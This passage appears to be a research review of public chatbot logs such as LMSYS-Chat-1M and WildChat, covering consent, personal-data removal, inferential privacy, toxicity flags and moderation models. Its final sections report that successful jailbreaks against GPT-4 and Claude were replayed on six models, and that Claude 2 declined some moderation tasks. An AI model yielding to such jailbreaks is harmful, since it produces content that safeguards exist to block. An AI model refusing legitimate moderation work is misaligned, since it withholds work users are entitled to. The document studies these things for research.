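Zheng and colleagues describe the site's users as mostly hobbyists and researchers who want to try the latest models, and Chiang and colleagues expect the same. Neither paper reports a user survey, so this is an informed guess. The users were talking to whatever models the site offered for free at the time. In LMSYS-Chat-1M they usually talked to Vicuna-13B, and they may not have given it tasks they would give a stronger model.

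The closest comparison is WildChat, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for the logs. It has about as many conversations as LMSYS-Chat-1M, but differs in several ways:

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average prompt length | 70 tokens | 296 tokens |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Share of turns in English | 78% | 53% |
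| Timestamps | No | Yes |
| User's country | No | Yes |
| Way to link a user's conversations | No | Hashed IP address |

The last three rows matter for anyone studying change over time. *RAW* (2026), a study of how users react to refusals, could group conversations by user and adjust for date in WildChat, but not in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers WildChat closer to people's real needs, because Arena users come to evaluate models. But WildChat's users are unusual too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that its chatbots required no account and lacked ChatGPT's usual limits. They may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted prohibited content. WildChat also contains a lot of automated traffic. When preparing the dataset for training, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one template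 in 81,196 conversations. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations.

These datasets still differ after adjusting for topic. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained classifiers to identify which dataset a conversation came from using only the user's messages. Accuracy was 78.7% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, compared with 50% by chance, and was still 74.9% after the researchers matched the two datasets on topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length. Accuracy was 77.4% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and the 2025 set, so the two Arena releases are about as easy to tell apart as LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

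*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a better reference for ordinary use. It classifies a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer service. By mid-2025, more than 70% of use was unrelated to work, and practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M, by contrast, are heavy on coding.

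Part of the contrast may arise because one analysis counted messages and the other clustered prompts. Data from consumer ChatGPT also leave out many programmers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues these statistics, excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents technical use.

WildChat's share of programming is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues put it at 6.7% of a sample of English conversations, about 1.6 times the ChatGPT figure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), a separate study with the same main title, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An earlier draft estimated that WildChat overstates programming by four to seven times compared with this broader sample. The two estimates probably differ because they use different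 classifiers and comparison groups.

As in the ChatGPT study, most of the donated conversations were not for work. In every country, 55% to 64% were personal, and coursework was about as common as work. The participants were paid online workers, two thirds of them men, so they don't represent their countries either. But they donated their existing ChatGPT histories, so the conversations come from the chatbot they normally used, not from a site for comparing models.

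Public logs can still give a rough picture of ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested whether WildChat could help predict how often models would misbehave in ChatGPT. WildChat roughly indicated which failures were more or less common, but recent ChatGPT conversations gave more accurate predictions.

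## Consent, personal information and toxic content in released logs

Visitors to Chatbot Arena accepted terms of use that allowed LMSYS to publish their messages to chatbots. The team then had to decide how to handle the personal details and offensive material in the logs.

### What users agreed to

In 2023, users had to accept the site's terms before they could chat. Zheng and colleagues treat this as consent to release the conversations. The site did not require users to register, charge them or pay them.

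*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) quotes the version of the notice shown on the site's Vicuna demo, which said the service "reserves the right to distribute" user dialogue under a Creative Commons Attribution license. This license lets anyone, including a company, reuse the text if they credit the source.

The notice was arguably enough for consent. Visitors who read it knew that strangers might see their conversations, and they could have used another chatbot. Many were probably hobbyists or researchers who understood what a public dataset was. The site had no accounts, so it had no list of names to attach to the logs.

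Users had to accept the terms to use the chatbot, so a click doesn't show that they had read the notice. Zhao and colleagues asked WildChat's users for consent twice, first on a general consent screen and then in a pop-up specifically about the possibility that their data might be published or shared. The pop-up is harder to overlook, but users had to accept that too. Withdrawing consent is also difficult. Someone without an account may be unable to prove which conversation is theirs, and deleting it from the original file doesn't remove it from copies that others have downloaded.

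Neither procedure covers the people users write about. If someone pastes in a colleague's email to draft a reply, or asks for a reference letter for a student, the log contains details about a person who did not consent. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, found private emails and a reference letter in WildChat. A user's acceptance of the terms is a defensible basis for publishing their own coding question, but it does not give permission on behalf of a colleague or student, whose privacy depends entirely on how well the publisher removes personal information.

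### From university project to company

Under Arena's current *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users keep ownership of their conversations but give the company a perpetual, irrevocable license to use them, publish them and earn money from them. Users also accept that they have "no expectation of privacy" in what they send. They must not enter medical, financial or other personal information, or include an identifiable person without that person's permission. These rules make users responsible for protecting other people, but they don't protect a colleague whose email a user pastes in without permission.

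Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to publish data that includes personal information and to share conversations with model developers, who may use them to improve their products. Zheng and colleagues relied on consent, but Arena now relies mainly on its "legitimate interests" for research on European users' data. This legal basis doesn't require consent but lets people object. Residents of some US states can ask for deletion, but Arena warns that it may not honor requests from people without an account because it may be unable to verify them.

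Arena has also changed its public promises. When it was called LMArena, it said in its FAQ, "We never share any personal information, just the conversation and votes." It could not guarantee this, because a conversation can contain personal information. In its current FAQ, Arena makes the weaker but more realistic promise that it de-identifies the data it shares. It also says that it uses conversations in private evaluations with model providers.

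In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that tells AI labs and other companies how models perform with Arena's users. By June 2026 the service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). That was more than three times the December figure, but the income depends on how much customers use the service and is not guaranteed to recur.

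Chatbot Arena was a university project supported by gifts and sponsors in 2023, but people who vote today also supply data for a commercial product. Arena says this openly, and voters still get free access to expensive models in return. However, the company keeps most of the data private, which makes contributing to open research a weaker reason to take part.

The current terms are little help in judging whether users consented to the release of the existing datasets, because even the September version of LMArena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2025) came after the last vote in the 2025 set. Judging consent to a particular release requires the notice that was in force when its users chatted.

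### What researchers may do with the data

Researchers who download LMSYS-Chat-1M also accept its license. According to *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026), the license permits research and commercial use but forbids passing the data to third parties, trying to identify people and inferring sensitive personal data. These terms are stricter than the Creative Commons license mentioned in the demo's notice. To let others check its work, a team can publish its code and the conversation IDs instead of the text.

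The same study handled the conversations carefully. With a few exceptions, it ran every model that read them on its own rented machine, so the text did not go to outside services. It also withheld tables with one row per request, because details such as token counts could link a row back to its conversation.

The ban on inferring sensitive data complicates privacy research, because researchers have to look for personal information to measure how much remains. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes a tool that extracts users' disclosures about themselves from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Its instructions exclude details about anyone else, partly because the conversations often contain fictional characters. Researchers planning similar work should ask the dataset's owners how they interpret the ban.

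### Removing personal information

The team tried to remove every conversation containing personally identifiable information (PII) from both 2023 releases. LMSYS wrote that it had "attempted" this for the 33,000 battles, and Zheng and colleagues wrote of their "best efforts" for the million conversations. Neither description names a tool or estimates how much PII the process missed.

Later descriptions of PII removal are more specific. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* started with 50,000 battles and used Microsoft's Azure AI service to remove those containing PII. Lin and colleagues searched by hand and removed the PII they found, which is feasible for about 10,000 messages but not for a million. They also labeled the messages themselves instead of hiring crowd workers, so that fewer people would see any PII they had missed.

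WildChat redacted identifying details, replacing or deleting them and keeping the rest of the text. It combined Microsoft's Presidio tool with custom rules to find names, phone numbers, email addresses and other details in at least ten languages. Lawyers at the Allen Institute for AI, which helped create WildChat, review each release.

They also replaced each IP address with a hash, a string of characters computed from it. The same address always produces the same hash, so researchers can group conversations that probably came from one person without seeing the address. This is safe only if the calculation includes a secret value. Otherwise, someone could hash all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look for matches. Grouping also creates a privacy risk, because several harmless conversations may together reveal who wrote them. LMSYS-Chat-1M avoids this risk because it has no user ID.

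Even a good filter can leave PII in many conversations in a dataset this large. If 3% of a million conversations contained PII and a filter caught 95% of them, it would remove 28,500 and leave 1,500. Both rates are assumptions, not measurements of any LMSYS dataset. A quick manual check could easily miss the remaining cases, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations left after filtering would contain only one or two with PII on average, and none about 21% of the time.

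### How much people disclose

*Trust No Bot* gives an idea of how much a filter can miss, though it did not study LMSYS data. Mireshghallah and colleagues studied English conversations from WildChat and from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share. They ran Azure's PII detector on samples from both and had GPT-4 label the tasks and sensitive topics in 5,000 WildChat conversations.

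The detector found PII in more than 70% of WildChat queries, even after Presidio had processed the dataset. The rate was 48% for translation and 16% for code editing, where people may paste in documents or files without noticing the personal details in them. Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive topics that don't count as PII, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

The detector behind the 70% figure counted names of people and organizations, many of them from fiction, and sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses, so the figure does not show that most queries identify a real person. Some of the finds were serious, including a real passport number and access keys for online services, which made up most of the strings labeled as bank account numbers. WildChat may have attracted unusually sensitive requests, so these rates are a poor estimate for Arena.

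The researchers reported the examples they found before publishing, and WildChat's makers then removed more sensitive information, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild*. The current public version leaves out conversations that Mireshghallah and colleagues flagged. People who downloaded an earlier version may still have them.

Prompts can remain useful after more thorough redaction. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tested how many personal details they could hide before an answer got worse. On prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, they could remove 85.7% of the details when GPT-5 answered, but only 19.3% with a very small model. This suggests a publisher could redact heavily if researchers mainly want to generate new answers with strong models. Heavy redaction is less suitable for studying the original answers, which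 may repeat or depend on the missing details.

### What redaction does not hide

People's writing style and topics can also reveal who they are. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested this with ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. It did not use LMSYS data either.

Zaman and Garimella used an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, first to remove messages in which users explicitly stated details such as their age, gender or religion, and then to predict each user's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages. They scored the predictions with weighted F1, which combines the share of predictions for each group that were correct with the share of the group's members that the model identified. Larger groups count for more, and a perfect score is 1.

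| Attribute | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.51 |

These scores were well above what the model would have achieved by always guessing the most common group. The first 5% of a history already contained most of the information about gender and country.

Details that stricter redaction would remove may partly explain the country result. In their introduction, Zaman and Garimella describe a step that removes names and places, but in their methods section they use it only to count disclosures. If place names stayed in the text, they would have made the task easier. Language probably helped too, since many Brazilians presumably wrote in Portuguese.

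The model also relied on stereotypes. It misidentified half of the women as men, apparently because it associated technical topics with men, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It assigned about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians to the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. Inference can therefore expose some people and attach false information to others.

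People in LMSYS-Chat-1M probably face a smaller threat, because its conversations are short and nothing links them to a user. The 2023 battles have user IDs, but users averaged only about 2.5 battles each, so most left little text. Frequent voters are more exposed, as are people with long evaluation sessions in the 2025 set.

### Why toxic conversations stayed in

LMSYS deliberately kept many offensive conversations so that researchers could study how people misuse chatbots and how well moderation tools work. It added flags from OpenAI's moderation system to the data, and warned that the 2023 battles were unsuitable for training chatbots without filtering.

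In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the system flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the total. It flagged 33,968 conversations for sexual content, 21,167 for harassment, 9,499 for violence, 3,591 for hate and 863 for self-harm. Some conversations fall into several categories. A flag may apply only to the model's answer, not to anything the user wrote.

Zhao and colleagues ran the same system on WildChat and on a random sample of 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in the sample. The sample is small, but the difference fits the suspicion that WildChat attracted more people looking for prohibited content.

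### What the flags miss

The best evidence on missed content comes from ToxicChat, which Lin and colleagues built from opening messages sent to the Vicuna demo between March 30 and April 12, 2023. Four researchers labeled the messages, but to save time they used Google's Perspective tool to set aside those that were almost certainly harmless. In a trial, this filter would have missed only one of 48 toxic messages. The final dataset has 10,166 messages, more than 99% of them in English. The researchers judged 7.10% toxic and labeled 1.75% as jailbreaks.

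OpenAI's moderation system found only 11.7% of the toxic messages in the human-labeled part of the test set. Of the messages it flagged, 84.3% were toxic. Removing flagged messages therefore deletes little harmless text but leaves most of the toxic text.

These figures describe an early version of the system and may not apply to LMSYS-Chat-1M. Still, people judged 7.1% of the opening messages in ToxicChat toxic, while the system flagged only about 5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, counting both messages and answers. Zheng and colleagues also found harmful conversations that the system had not flagged, and they expect the true number of harmful conversations to be higher.

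Adding another moderation tool helps find more toxic messages. In WildChat, OpenAI's system flagged 6.05% of user messages and Detoxify, a free tool, flagged 8.12%, but both flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic.

Training on real chatbot messages helps a model detect toxic ones better than training on older datasets does. Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on half of ToxicChat, and it detected 68.7% of the toxic messages in the other half. The same model detected 37.2% when trained on a mix of six older datasets, including collections of social media posts. People often ask a chatbot for toxic content in polite language, which a tool trained to detect abusive posts can miss.

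### The moderation model

Zheng and colleagues used LMSYS-Chat-1M to build their own moderation model. They took 1,000 strongly flagged messages from each of the five categories and 1,000 ordinary ones, and had GPT-4 explain each label. They trained Vicuna-7B on these explanations, along with 3,000 ShareGPT conversations for variety.

The test consisted mainly of toxic messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's system had missed, plus 25 harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues scored each model with micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all categories, then combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of toxic content found.

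| Model | Micro-F1 without an example | With one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B after training | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI's updated moderation system | 0.36 | – |
| Vicuna-7B before training | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Claude 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The trained model scored close to GPT-4 and is small enough for a team to run itself, without sending sensitive messages to an outside company. But the test is too small to show which of the two is better. It also puts OpenAI's moderation system at a disadvantage, because Zheng and colleagues chose messages that its predecessor had failed to flag. Claude 2 scored poorly partly because it declined some of the moderation tasks.

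### Jailbreaks and later releases

The logs also contain successful jailbreaks, including some against GPT-4 and Claude. Zheng and colleagues selected 50 jailbreak conversations and tried them on six models. The moderation system flagged 16% of Llama-2-13B-chat's answers, 18% of Claude 2's, 34% each of GPT-4's and GPT-3.5-Turbo's, 66% of Vicuna-13B's and 74% of Alpaca-13B's. Safety training clearly lowered the rates, but the true rates may be higher because the system tends to miss toxic text. All six models date from 2023, so the results reveal little about current ones.

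Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people could use ToxicChat to train toxic models or to find messages that evade moderation. They released it anyway, behind an access request form, because several popular chatbots had no safety filter or relied on tools their study had shown unreliable.

Some later releases leave out toxic content instead. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* removed conversations that OpenAI's system had flagged, and the current public version of WildChat excludes toxic conversations. This protects readers and makes the data safer for training, but it limits what researchers can test. For example, Arena voters tend to vote against refusals even when a request is toxic, and a benchmark without most of those requests will rarely show whether a reward model has learned to do the same.
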